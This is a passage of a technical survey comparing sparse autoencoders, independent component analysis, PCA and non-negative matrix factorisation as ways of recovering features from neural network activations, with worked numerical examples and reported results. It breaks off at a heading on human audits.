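# Dictionary learning, independent component analysis and non-negative matrix factorisation of neural activations: do they recover the same features?

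## Activations, features and the decomposition problem

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Much of it relies on decomposition, in which researchers record the numbers that pass through a layer and split them into simpler parts that they hope a person can understand. Three families of methods do this under different assumptions. Dictionary learning, today mostly in the form of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), represents the data using a large set of directions, only a few of which are active at once. Independent component analysis (ICA) searches for directions along which the data look least like a Gaussian bell curve. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) reconstructs the data by adding parts together, never subtracting them. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) describe the aim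 as carving a network "at its joints", and report broad agreement that how to do this correctly remains a central problem of the field.

### The activation matrix

A neural network processes an input in layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, and the list it produces for one input is called an activation. An input can be as small as a token (a word or piece of a word), a patch of an image or a square on a chessboard. If the list has d entries, the activation is a point in d-dimensional space, and a neuron is one of the d coordinates.

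To study a layer, researchers run many inputs through the network and stack the activations as the rows of a matrix X, with n rows and d columns. In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) built such matrices for three language models. They sampled one million token positions from a public collection of text and recorded the residual stream at each, which is the running sum to which every layer of the model adds its output. Each row therefore depends on both the token and the words before it. Some rows were much longer vectors than the rest, so they rescaled every row to length one before fitting anything. *Decomposing Activations into Features* (Hänni, Mendel and Kozaronek, 2023) describes a matrix that McGrath and colleagues built for AlphaZero, a chess-playing program. They took 10,000 game positions, each with 64 squares and one vector of 256 numbers per square, which gave 640,000 rows and 256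 columns.

### One product, many factorisations

A decomposition replaces X by a product of two matrices:

X ≈ ZD

The matrix D is the dictionary. Each of its k rows is an atom, a direction in activation space. The matrix Z holds the codes, and its entry in row i and column j is the amount of atom j in activation i. Every activation thus becomes a weighted sum of atoms. An atom and its column of codes together make up a component. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) showed that several methods used on image classifiers all minimise the squared difference between X and ZD and differ only in their constraints. K-means clustering assigns each activation exactly one atom. NMF has no negative numbers in either matrix. A sparse autoencoder computes the codes with a small network and keeps most of them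 at zero.

Without constraints, the problem has no unique solution. For any invertible k-by-k matrix M, (ZM)(M⁻¹D) = ZD, so the codes ZM and the atoms M⁻¹D reconstruct X exactly as well as Z and D do. For example, suppose two neurons have activations (3, 1) on one input and (1, 3) on another. Each line below reconstructs both activations without error.

| Atoms | Codes for (3, 1) | Codes for (1, 3) |
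|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 3 and 1 | 1 and 3 |
| (1, 1) and (1, −1) | 2 and 1 | 2 and −1 |
| (3, 1) and (1, 3) | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |

The matrix M with rows (½, ½) and (½, −½) converts the top line into the middle one, and the rows of its inverse, (1, 1) and (1, −1), are the new atoms. A reader of the top line would conclude that both inputs contain the same two ingredients in different amounts. The middle line looks like a shared part plus a contrast that changes sign, and the bottom line looks like two unrelated things, one per input. More data would not help, because the same M converts the codes of every additional row.

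Statisticians have known about this difficulty for about as long as they have factored tables of numbers. *Spectral Learning on Matrices and Tensors* (2020) illustrates it with a simplified version of Charles Spearman's 1904 work on human intelligence. A table of students' test scores can be split into verbal and quantitative ability in more than one way, and the splits give different estimates of each student's abilities. Reordering the atoms, or doubling an atom and halving its codes, is always possible and harmless. A factorisation is identifiable if its constraints rule out every M except those that only reorder or rescale the atoms. *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* (2018) explains that identifiability can depend on the criterion used for fitting as well as on how the data arose. The conditions for identifiability differ from method to method.

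### Neurons as units

The top line of the table amounts to reading neurons one at a time, which is the obvious place to start and where early interpretability work began. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) observed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that neurons with a single clear meaning seem rare in large language models.

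A choice of coordinates alone can make neurons respond to more than one feature. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give the simplest case, in which two features lie on two neurons, one each, and the plane is then rotated by 45 degrees. Both neurons now respond to both features, although the two feature directions are still at right angles and no information is lost. In some parts of a network, nothing prevents such a rotation. Elhage and colleagues point out that multiplying all of a model's word vectors by an invertible matrix, and the weights that follow by its inverse, gives an identical model with different coordinates. The residual stream can be rotated in the same way. But where the network applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, the function singles out the neuron axes and makes features more likely to line up with them.

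For layers of that second kind, the case against neurons is weaker than it used to look. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced how Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects. About 200 neurons, measured just after the nonlinearity, accounted for the behaviour almost completely, making them comparable to SAE components. Earlier comparisons had taken their "neurons" from the layer's output, where circuits are about a hundred times larger. This is good evidence that neurons can be a compact basis for tracing a computation, although a neuron in such a circuit can still respond to several unrelated things.

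A better unit would stand for what is usually called a "feature", a word the literature uses loosely. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, directions and circuit nodes among the things the word has referred to, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) separates the thing inside the network that carries information from the information it carries. The most important distinction here is between features and components. A feature is a property that the network itself represents, while a component is whatever a decomposition method returns. Every method returns components, whether or not the network has features that match them.

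### Superposition

Polysemantic neurons may also have a deeper cause, superposition. According to this hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. At most d directions can be mutually perpendicular in d dimensions, but if a small overlap is tolerable, the number of available directions grows exponentially with d.

Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the effect in very small networks, which they trained to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Fitting in more features than dimensions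 makes them interfere with each other. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calculates that when two neighbouring features in the pentagon are active, measuring the first gives 1.31 instead of the true value of 1.

Sparsity, meaning that each feature is rarely active, keeps the error small when there are more features than neurons. Shi and colleagues show why with two features and a single neuron. One feature raises the neuron's activation and the other lowers it, and each is active with probability p. A readout that assigns positive values to the first feature and negative values to the second fails only when both are active, which happens with probability p². For p = 0.05, this readout recovers about 95% of the variance of each feature. The best linear readout recovers half, however rare the features are, so the nonlinear step is essential.

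If superposition is common, a dictionary with d atoms or fewer must miss features, so researchers need an overcomplete one, with more atoms than dimensions. Sharkey and colleagues give this as a main reason the field moved from classical dimensionality reduction to sparse dictionary learning. But overcompleteness adds a second ambiguity, because knowing all the atoms is no longer enough to determine the codes. In the pentagon, any two of the five atoms can express any point of the plane. If one feature is active, using as few atoms as possible identifies it. If two are active, all ten pairs of atoms generally fit perfectly, so this rule cannot identify the right pair.

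It is not yet known whether large language models do this. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat superposition as a hypothesis. They note that polysemantic neurons can arise in networks that have enough neurons for all their features, and that dictionary learning can return interpretable components even where there is no superposition. An overcomplete dictionary of interpretable atoms is therefore weak evidence that the network needed so many.

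### Principal component analysis, and how a unique answer can be wrong

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the oldest and simplest way to remove the freedom in M. It subtracts the mean activation, finds the direction along which the remaining data vary most, then the direction of greatest variance at right angles to the first, and so on. These directions are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix. In the two-neuron example, the mean is (2, 2) and subtracting it leaves plus or minus (1, −1), so PCA gives the middle line of the table. If the variances along the successive directions all differ, the directions are unique up to sign. *The curse of isotropy* (2023) warns that when the variances are nearly equal, the components can be arbitrary mixtures of more interpretable factors.

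PCA also gives the smallest squared error possible with k atoms, but we can infer little about the atoms from that error. On ResNet50, an image classifier, Fel and colleagues measured a relative error of 0.54 for PCA, 0.57 for NMF and 0.66 for k-means, but the three methods returned quite different atoms.

Both of PCA's constraints can prevent it from recovering a network's features. If a network represents "cat" and "car" as two directions 60 degrees apart, and the two features are independent and equally variable, the variance is greatest along their sum, at 1.5 times that of either feature, and least along their difference, at 0.5 times. PCA must return orthogonal directions, so it returns "cat plus car" and "cat minus car", which Elhage and colleagues use as examples of mixtures that should not be called features. If the two directions were at right angles, the variance would be the same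 in every direction of the plane, and PCA could not distinguish the features from any other orthogonal pair. *A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis* (2014) attributes such failures to the fact that PCA removes only correlations and leaves any other structure in place. ICA starts from that remaining structure.

Variance is also an unreliable guide to a network's features. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained to report two properties of its input, one easy to compute and one hard. The network learned both perfectly, and its last layer read both out in the same way. Yet in the penultimate layer, the easy property accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for about 5%. The leading principal components clearly separated the inputs by the easy property and showed almost no trace of the hard one. The gap narrowed when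 the network learned the hard property first, so part of it came from the order of learning. Fel and colleagues give an example from vision. In a set of pictures that are all of dogs, a dog's head is in every picture, so it contributes no variance and may not appear in the PCA at all.

### Three senses of "real"

The question of whether a component is a real feature has three possible meanings, which researchers do not always distinguish.

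The most modest claim about a component is that it is present in the data. This holds if the activations have the pattern, for example if one can predict some property of the input from them better than by guessing. Shi and colleagues rank this lowest of six kinds of claim. A network's activations may carry a great deal of information that no later layer uses.

Another test is whether the network's computation uses the component. Researchers check this by strengthening or suppressing the component and seeing whether the output changes as expected. Lampinen and colleagues require both reliable readout and such an effect before they call something a representation, and Barez and colleagues include causal relevance in their definition of a feature. This test is stronger, but it does not remove the ambiguity in M. If later layers respond to "cat" and to "car", pushing the activation along "cat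 plus car" will also change the output in a way that makes sense.

The remaining sense is independence of the method, meaning that a different procedure with different constraints would have found the same thing. Sharkey and colleagues report a failure of this kind in which only the training data changed. SAEs trained on ordinary text generally had no good component for a chat model's refusal of harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat-formatted text did. They call this dependence on the data undesirable because people had hoped the method would find the fundamental units of computation.

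A component can pass one of these tests and fail another. The network used Lampinen's hard property, but PCA almost missed it, so a method's failure to find a feature does not show that the feature is absent. Two methods may also agree because they share an assumption, in which case their agreement adds little to what either found alone. Dictionary learning, ICA and NMF impose different constraints on the same product ZD. If they return the same atoms from the same activations, those atoms could be features of the network or just a statistical pattern that all three sets of constraints pick out. It is also an open question whether, when the atoms differ, any one method has a better claim to show what the network represents.

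## Dictionary learning and sparse autoencoders

Dictionary learning constrains the factorisation X ≈ ZD by requiring most of the codes to be zero. Classical algorithms search for the best codes for each activation separately. An SAE predicts them with a small network, which is far faster but less accurate. In work on sparsity, k is the number of codes that may be non-zero in one activation, so from here on m is the number of atoms.

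### The sparse coding problem

If the dictionary is already known, the problem for one activation x is to

minimise ‖x − zD‖² subject to ‖z‖₀ ≤ k

where ‖z‖₀ is the number of non-zero codes. This is sparse coding. In dictionary learning the atoms are unknown too, and the aim is to find the atoms and codes that minimise the total error over all activations, with every atom scaled to length one.

The method makes two strong assumptions, that each activation is close to a weighted sum of fixed feature directions and that only a few features are active at once. The analyst must also choose m and k, because the lowest achievable error never rises as either one grows and so cannot be used to identify the right values. The assumption of linearity may fail in parts of a network. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) describes SAEs as approximating curved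 surfaces in activation space with flat patches. A feature that lay along such a surface would be recovered as several components.

Even with a known dictionary, sparse coding is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. For m = 4,096 and k = 64, there are more than 10¹⁴⁰ combinations of atoms to try. Researchers therefore use approximations. Orthogonal matching pursuit picks the atom that overlaps most with the activation and subtracts its best fit. It then repeats this with what is left, refitting the codes of all the chosen atoms each time, until it has k atoms. Basis pursuit replaces the count of non-zero codes with the sum of their absolute values, called the L1 norm. This makes the problem convex, so every local minimum is also a global minimum.

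### One round of K-SVD

The best-known classical algorithm for learning the atoms as well is K-SVD, which Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006) introduced in *K-SVD*. Each round begins with the current dictionary and uses a pursuit algorithm to find at most k codes for every activation. It then goes through the atoms one at a time. For each atom, the algorithm:

1. selects the activations that currently use the atom;
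2. subtracts the contributions of all the other atoms, leaving the part that this atom has to explain;
3. uses a singular value decomposition (SVD) to find the single direction, with one amount per activation, that best fits these remainders;
4. stores the direction as the new atom and the amounts as its new codes.

Suppose two activations use the atom (1, 0), and their remainders are (2, 1) and (4, 2). The atom can match only the first coordinate of each, with codes 2 and 4, which leaves a squared error of 1 + 4 = 5. The SVD changes the atom to (0.89, 0.45), the codes become 2.24 and 4.47, and the error falls to zero.

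The update must leave out activations that do not use the atom, since fitting them could make codes nonzero that should stay at zero. An update therefore can never add the atom to a new activation, so every round needs a fresh search for codes. If that search were exact, the error would never rise and K-SVD would converge to a local minimum. With k = 1 and every nonzero code fixed at 1, the algorithm reduces to k-means.

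### One activation through a sparse autoencoder

An SAE has the same kind of dictionary but computes the codes in a single pass:

a = (x − b)W + c

z = σ(a)

x̂ = zD + b

W is the encoder's weight matrix, with one column per atom, and b and c are offsets. The sparsifier σ sets most entries of a to zero. The decoder multiplies the remaining entries by their atoms to give the reconstruction x̂. Training adjusts W, D, b and c together by gradient descent.

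For example, take a layer with two neurons and an SAE with three atoms, 120 degrees apart: A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). To keep the numbers simple, let the offsets be zero and let the encoder's weights equal the atoms. The activation A + B = (0.5, 0.87) then passes through the following steps:

- **Encoder.** The overlaps of the activation with A, B and C are 0.5, 0.5 and −1.
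- **Sparsifier.** The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero, so the codes are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.
- **Decoder.** The reconstruction is 0.5A + 0.5B = (0.25, 0.43).
- **Loss.** The squared error is 0.25. An L1 penalty with weight λ = 0.1 adds 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.1, for a total of 0.35.

The SAE has recovered the right atoms, but each coefficient is half its correct value. Training can reduce such errors by changing the weights, but it cannot remove all of them.

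### Ways of enforcing sparsity

SAE designs differ mainly in the sparsifier and the loss.

| Design | Codes | Loss for one activation |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | z_j = max(0, a_j) | ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_j z_j |
| TopK | z_j = a_j if a_j is among the k largest entries of a, otherwise 0 | ‖x − x̂‖² |
| BatchTopK | z_j = a_j if a_j is among the Bk largest entries in a batch of B activations, otherwise 0 | ‖x − x̂‖² |
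| Matryoshka | any of the above | Σ_i ‖x − x̂_i‖², where x̂_i uses only the first m_i atoms and m₁ < m₂ < … ≤ m |

The L1 penalty works only if the atoms have a fixed length. Otherwise, as Barez and colleagues explain, training could shrink all the codes and lengthen the atoms to compensate, which lowers the penalty without making the codes sparser. The penalty also causes shrinkage. If an activation contains an amount s of a single atom, the loss (s − z)² + λz is lowest at z = s − λ/2, so the code z is too small even when the atom is exactly right.

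TopK has no penalty, so it avoids this shrinkage. The analyst sets the number of active components directly, and published values commonly lie between 32 and 150. But every activation gets the same number, however simple or complicated it is. BatchTopK fixes only the average number across a batch, so with two activations and k = 2, one might get three components and the other might get one. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the selection across the batch, so the codes for one activation no longer depend on the others. JumpReLU, another common design, learns a separate threshold for each component.

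Matryoshka SAEs, which Bart Bussmann and colleagues introduced in 2025, change the loss. They order the atoms and train several nested dictionaries at once, each of which must reconstruct the activation without the later atoms. This pushes the early atoms towards general patterns and the later ones towards details.

No sparse autoencoder design is best on every measure. Barez and colleagues report that JumpReLU has given the lowest reconstruction error at a given sparsity, but that such gains do not reliably improve performance on practical tasks.

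### Speed and scale

The advantage of an SAE over classical sparse coding is that it does most of the work of finding codes once, during training. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) calls this amortised inference. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that the idea has a long history in sparse coding and is most attractive when both the dataset and the dictionary are large.

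An SAE's encoder is much faster than orthogonal matching pursuit. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, Mendoza-Smith (2026) trained an SAE with 4,096 atoms on Pythia-70M, a small language model, and compared the two methods on those atoms. On one graphics processor, the encoder handled about 2.25 million tokens per second and pursuit handled 207. But pursuit was more accurate, with a relative error of 0.279 against the encoder's 0.365.

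This speed has made very large dictionaries possible. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, cite one with 16 million atoms for OpenAI's GPT-4. Training dictionaries for every layer of a model takes a lot of computation, so many researchers rely on public releases. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope (2024) contains more than 400 SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, with over 30 million components in total. Its developers say it took more than a fifth of the computation used to train GPT-3. Llama Scope has 256 SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, with roughly 32,000 or 128,000 atoms each. Barez and colleagues list Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2, its successor for Gemma 3, as the main open resources for models above 10 billion parameters.

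### The amortisation gap

The encoder is fast, but its codes can differ from the best sparse codes for the same dictionary. This difference is called the amortisation gap. In the example with atoms A, B and C, a search over pairs of non-negative codes finds the exact answer, 1 for A and 1 for B. No encoder of the form above can be right for every pair of atoms and also whenever a single atom is active. The weights that measure A must give 1 for A. Because A + B + C = 0, the same weights must give a total of −1 for B and C, so at least one of those atoms lowers the measurement of A when it is active alongside A. An offset does not help, because it would make the code for A wrong when A is active alone.

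O'Neill and colleagues proved a general version of this result. If there are more atoms than dimensions and at least two atoms can be active together, an encoder with one linear layer followed by a ReLU cannot recover every sparse code, even where recovery is possible in principle. The theorem is about exact recovery in the worst case, so it doesn't show how large the errors are on typical activations.

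Their experiments on synthetic data suggest that the errors can matter. Each data point mixed 3 of 16 atoms in 8 dimensions, and the methods had to learn both the atoms and the codes. Sparse coding recovered the true codes over 10% better than the SAE did, and the true atoms about 10% better.

The comparison was less clear on the language model GPT-2 Small, where the results do not establish which method is better. The SAE had a normalised error of 0.061 with about 36 active components per token. Sparse coding had a higher error, 0.070, but used about 19 components once the researchers discarded negligible codes. They had not tuned sparse coding for data of this size. An encoder with an extra hidden layer improved on the SAE, with an error of 0.055 and 31 active components, which suggests that part of the gap comes from the simplicity of the usual encoder.

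A more accurate search helps little if the atoms are wrong. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on synthetic activations with known atoms. They then kept the SAEs' atoms but replaced the encoders with FISTA, an algorithm that solves the L1 version of sparse coding step by step for each input. The match with the true codes barely improved. When they gave FISTA the true atoms, the match was nearly perfect, so the poor atoms were the main problem. Mendoza-Smith's lower error with pursuit therefore shows that pursuit uses the SAE's atoms better, but those atoms may still not match the network's features.

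Classical dictionary learning did not solve the problem either. In the same study, it recovered 100 atoms almost perfectly from about 1,000 examples, but with 5,000 atoms the directions it learned were mostly wrong. It is still more practical than its reputation suggests. Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran a classical algorithm with 16,384 atoms on the language model Gemma 2 2B, although Nelson and colleagues write that such algorithms fail to scale to the millions or billions of tokens that SAEs can handle. A classifier using the classical algorithm's codes was on average 1.2 percentage points more accurate than one using a TopK SAE's codes.

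### Known faults

Besides these errors in the codes, and a tendency to return different atoms when trained again, SAEs have several recurring faults.

Some components, which SAE researchers call latents, are never active. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) counts a latent as dead if it has been inactive for 10 million tokens. In the GPT-2 experiment of O'Neill and colleagues, 11% of the SAE's latents were dead, and Barez and colleagues give a range of 10–50% for poorly tuned SAEs. A latent that is never active receives little or no training signal, so it tends to stay dead. One remedy is to reset it using an activation that the SAE reconstructs badly. Aharon and colleagues had earlier recommended a similar repair for K-SVD, replacing a rarely used atom with the worst-represented example. Another remedy for dead latents is an extra loss term, AuxK, which trains them to reconstruct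 the error left by the other latents. According to *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, AuxK eliminates almost all dead latents. Dead latents waste capacity, but they are easy to detect and do not mislead anyone about what the network represents.

Feature splitting is harder to interpret. A component in a small dictionary may be active on the word "bank" in every context. A larger dictionary may have separate components for investment banks and river banks, which looks like an improvement, or its extra components may be active on the word regardless of its meaning. Since the analyst chooses the dictionary size, we cannot infer the number of features in the network from the number of components.

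In feature absorption, a general component is inactive on inputs where it should be active, because a more specific component is active in its place. Barez and colleagues give the example of a component for words that start with S, which may be inactive on "short" because a component for that word is active instead.

The sparsity constraint encourages absorption. Suppose the activation for "short" is the sum of two perpendicular directions of length one, one for the initial S and one for the word itself. Reconstructing it with two separate atoms takes two codes of 1, with an L1 penalty of 2λ. A single atom along the sum reconstructs it equally well with one code of 1.41 and a penalty of 1.41λ. In a TopK SAE, the merged atom also leaves room for another active component. Since "short" always starts with S, merging never causes an error. The separate initial-S component then seems to detect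 an initial S but stays inactive on words like "short", and its most active examples may not reveal these exceptions. Matryoshka training works against absorption because the general atoms must also reconstruct the activation without the specific ones.

SAEs often contain pairs of atoms that point in nearly opposite directions. Nelson and colleagues cite this finding from Zhu and colleagues and attribute it to non-negative codes. In the earlier example of the activations (3, 1) and (1, 3), the contrast (1, −1) had a code of 1 for the first and −1 for the second. One atom is enough for this contrast if codes can be negative, but otherwise the dictionary also needs (−1, 1). TopK does not strictly forbid negative codes, but Mendoza-Smith found none in the trained SAEs he checked.

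A variant called AbsTopK keeps the k codes with the largest absolute values along with their signs, so one atom can represent two opposite directions. This suits a network that uses both directions for one feature, but it would combine two separate features into one component if they shared a line, like the opposite pairs in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues. The directions alone do not show whether an opposite pair is one feature that the SAE has split or two features that the network represents on the same line.

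## Independent component analysis

Independent component analysis (ICA) assumes that the codes of different components are statistically independent, so that knowing one code gives no information about the others. It does not require the codes to be sparse. Hyvärinen and Oja's *Independent Component Analysis* (2000) introduces the method with the example of two people talking at once in a room with two microphones. Each microphone records a different weighted sum of the voices, and ICA recovers both voices from the recordings without knowing the weights. In a neural network, the neurons correspond to the microphones, the codes to the voices and the atoms to the weights.

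ICA has worked well where people already know the sources. Hyvärinen and Oja describe an experiment with 122 magnetic sensors around a person's head. The experimenters asked the person to blink, look from side to side and bite, and they put a digital watch a metre away. ICA returned separate components for the blinks, the eye movements, the biting, the heartbeat and the watch. This kind of check isn't possible for language models, because nobody has a list of their features.

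### Why mixtures look more Gaussian than their sources

By the central limit theorem, a sum of many independent quantities tends towards a Gaussian distribution. Even a sum of two is usually closer to Gaussian than either quantity alone. ICA therefore searches for the directions along which the data look least Gaussian, since these are the least likely to be mixtures.

Excess kurtosis gives a simple version of the argument. For a code z with mean zero and variance one, it is E[z⁴] − 3, where E is the average over activations. It is zero for a Gaussian, positive for a heavy-tailed distribution and negative for a flat one. Suppose two independent features both have excess kurtosis κ, and a direction picks up an amount q₁ of one and q₂ of the other, with q₁² + q₂² = 1 so that the variance stays at one. The excess kurtosis of the mixture is

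(q₁⁴ + q₂⁴)κ

If two independent features each have excess kurtosis κ, a mixture of them has excess kurtosis κ only if one of the two amounts is zero, and κ/2 if the amounts are equal. A binary feature that is on 5% of the time has an excess kurtosis of about 15. An equal mixture of two such features has an excess kurtosis of about 7.5, and an equal mixture of 100 has about 0.15. In a network with many independent features, a random direction will usually mix many of them, so the activations along it will look almost Gaussian.

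Kurtosis depends on fourth powers, so a few extreme activations can determine its value. It can also miss clear departures from a Gaussian distribution. For example, an on-off feature that is on 21% of the time has an excess kurtosis of almost zero.

### Centring and whitening

ICA begins with PCA. Let μ be the mean activation, E the matrix whose columns are the principal directions, and Λ the diagonal matrix of the variances along them. The whitened activation is

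y = (x − μ)EΛ^(−1/2)

Whitening rotates each activation onto the principal components, then divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. The whitened data have variance one in every direction and no correlations.

Whitening corrects the fault that made PCA fail on "cat" and "car". It divides the coordinate along their sum by 1.22 and the coordinate along their difference by 0.71, which widens the angle between the two features from 60 degrees to exactly 90. Whitening makes any set of uncorrelated features perpendicular, provided there are no more features than dimensions, so only a rotation remains to be found. For GPT-2 Small, with 768 dimensions, whitening reduces the number of unknowns from 589,824 to 294,528. PCA cannot choose the rotation, because the data stay white under any rotation.

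Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, whitened activations from Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B before training SAEs on them. They added a small constant to each variance before dividing, because whitening would otherwise multiply directions with almost no variance by a very large number. They also stored the inverse transformation so that they could measure reconstruction error in the original space. Whitening lowered the share of variance that ReLU SAEs explained from 0.81 to 0.77 on average. They suggest that some low-variance directions are noise, and that whitening made the SAEs use capacity on them.

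ICA can also discard real features. Hyvärinen and Oja recommend removing the directions with the least variance to reduce noise and overfitting, but a network may use low-variance directions, as in the experiment of Lampinen and colleagues.

### The search for a rotation

Most implementations replace kurtosis with a measure that is less sensitive to extreme values. For a unit vector w in the whitened space, the code is y·w, and the quantity to maximise is

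J(w) = (E[G(y·w)] − E[G(ν)])², with G(u) = log cosh u

where ν is a Gaussian variable with mean zero and variance one. For large u, log cosh u grows in proportion to u itself, so a single extreme activation has limited influence.

The average of G is 0.37 for a Gaussian, 0.21 for the feature that is on 5% of the time and 0.27 for an equal mixture of two such features. J is therefore 0.028 for the pure feature and 0.010 for the mixture. Liu and Han write the objective more simply, as maximising the average of G, which taken literally would favour the mixture, because heavy-tailed codes have a lower average.

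FastICA, the algorithm that Hyvärinen published in 1999, finds a maximum of J as follows:

1. Start with a random unit vector w.
2. Compute w⁺ = E[y tanh(y·w)] − E[1 − tanh²(y·w)]w.
3. Rescale w⁺ to length one and use it as the new w.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the old and new vectors lie on the same line.

The update is an approximate form of Newton's method and has no step size to tune. If the data are Gaussian, the two terms in step 2 cancel except for sampling error, so the algorithm cannot identify any components.

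The procedure could find the same component repeatedly if it is run separately from several starting points. One way to prevent this is to find the components one at a time and keep each new vector perpendicular to the earlier ones. Liu and Han instead update all the vectors in parallel. If the vectors are the columns of a matrix Q, each round ends by replacing Q with Q(QᵀQ)^(−1/2), which makes the columns perpendicular again without giving any of them priority. Hyvärinen and Oja show that maximising total non-Gaussianity while keeping the vectors perpendicular is equivalent to making the codes as independent as possible. The equivalence is exact for an ideal measure of non-Gaussianity, which J only approximates.

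FastICA converges very quickly if the data are a mixture of independent sources and the sample is large. *Robust Independent Component Analysis by Iterative Maximization of the Kurtosis Contrast* (2010) reports that FastICA can slow down or fail near saddle points, particularly with small samples. It may also converge when the data are not such a mixture, but the components are then just the least Gaussian directions it could find, so convergence is not evidence that a network has independent features.

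### Reading and writing directions

The whole procedure amounts to one linear map from activations to codes and another map back:

z = (x − μ)W, with W = EΛ^(−1/2)Q

x = μ + zD, with D = W⁻¹

Each component thus has two directions. Its column of W is the reading direction, used to compute the code. Its row of D is the writing direction, or atom, which the component adds to the activation.

A feature's reading and writing directions differ unless its atom is perpendicular to all the others. Let the atom for "cat" be (1, 0) and the atom for "car" be (0.5, 0.87). The reading direction for "cat" is (1, −0.58), which is 30 degrees away from the "cat" atom and perpendicular to the "car" atom. It correctly gives a code of 0 for an activation that contains only "car". Projecting the same activation onto the "cat" atom would give 0.5, as if the activation were partly about cats.

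An SAE also has reading directions, in its encoder, and writing directions, in its decoder, but it learns them separately, whereas in ICA either set determines the other. Liu and Han used the reading directions to find the inputs on which a component is strongest, and the writing directions to compare components with SAE atoms and to change the model's activations.

### Limits of the standard method

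In a space of d dimensions, at most d directions can be perpendicular, so ICA returns at most d components. On the toy network that stored five features as a pentagon in a plane, it could return only two. On GPT-2 Small it can return at most 768, while SAEs often have tens of thousands of latents, so under heavy superposition ICA would miss most features or mix them together. Liu and Han's list of *Future projects* includes trying variants of ICA without this limit, and fitting standard ICA to several kinds of text and pooling the results.

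ICA codes can be positive or negative, and which side is called positive is arbitrary. One atom can therefore cover two opposite directions that would take two atoms in an SAE. But the two sides may be unrelated, so Liu and Han allowed them to have different labels.

ICA also does not limit the number of active components. Almost every component has a non-zero code on every activation, although a heavy-tailed code is close to zero most of the time. With a full set of d components, the reconstruction error is zero for any rotation, so it is not evidence that the components are right.

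The assumption of independence is also doubtful. Barez and colleagues note that a network's features may depend on each other. For example, a feature for the word "short" and one for an initial S cannot be independent.

### Fitting language-model activations

Much of the earlier work applied ICA to word embeddings, which give each word one vector regardless of context. Hiroaki Yamagiwa and colleagues did this in 2023, as did Tomáš Musil and David Mareček in 2024. Liu and Han credit this line of work with finding interpretable components. Researchers applied ICA to the internal activations of language models mainly as a baseline for SAEs, and in an early comparison its components were no more interpretable than SAE features.

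Liu and Han argue that this comparison was unfair because standard FastICA often fails on such data. Activations with unusually large norms at some token positions act as outliers and distort the covariance matrix, and hence the whitening. The usual stopping rule is also very strict, because it accepts a fit only when every component moves by less than a threshold, here 0.0001, in a single round. With hundreds of components, a few that keep oscillating can cause the fit for the whole layer to be rejected.

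ICA can also be difficult to fit to text embeddings. Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance*, applied a standard ICA implementation to the outputs of 25 text-embedding models. With many components, the fits failed to converge or gave no clear signal, so they reported results for 32 and 64 components. They attributed this to their small and uniform datasets.

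*ICA Lens* makes three changes to the standard procedure:

- **Row normalisation.** Every activation is scaled to length one before centring and whitening. This removes the outliers, along with any information carried by an activation's length.
- **The 95% rule.** If the strict test fails, a layer still passes when 95% of its components have settled. Liu and Han keep the others but mark them as unstable. In a GPT-2 Small layer with 768 components, there can be up to 38 of these.
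- **Refitting.** If a layer fails both tests, the algorithm tries again with half as many components, and continues halving down to a minimum of 16.

Liu and Han tested the first two changes on the 12 layers of GPT-2 Small. The table shows how many layers passed without refitting.

| Activations used | Raw, strict test | Normalised, strict test | Raw, with 95% rule | Normalised, with 95% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
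| 1,000 | 2 | 9 | 2 | 9 |
| 3,000 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 100,000 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 10 |

With a million activations, the two changes together raised the number of accepted layers from 2 to 10 and cut total iterations by 21.5%. Normalisation alone raised the number of accepted layers to 8, so part of the improvement comes from the more lenient test. With 100,000 activations, normalisation sped up the fits but did not increase the number of accepted layers.

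The top row shows why the number of accepted layers is a weak measure of quality. With only 1,000 activations in 768 dimensions, ICA has almost enough freedom to find a direction that singles out any one activation. Nine layers converged, but many of their components may be artefacts of the small sample.

### The human audit

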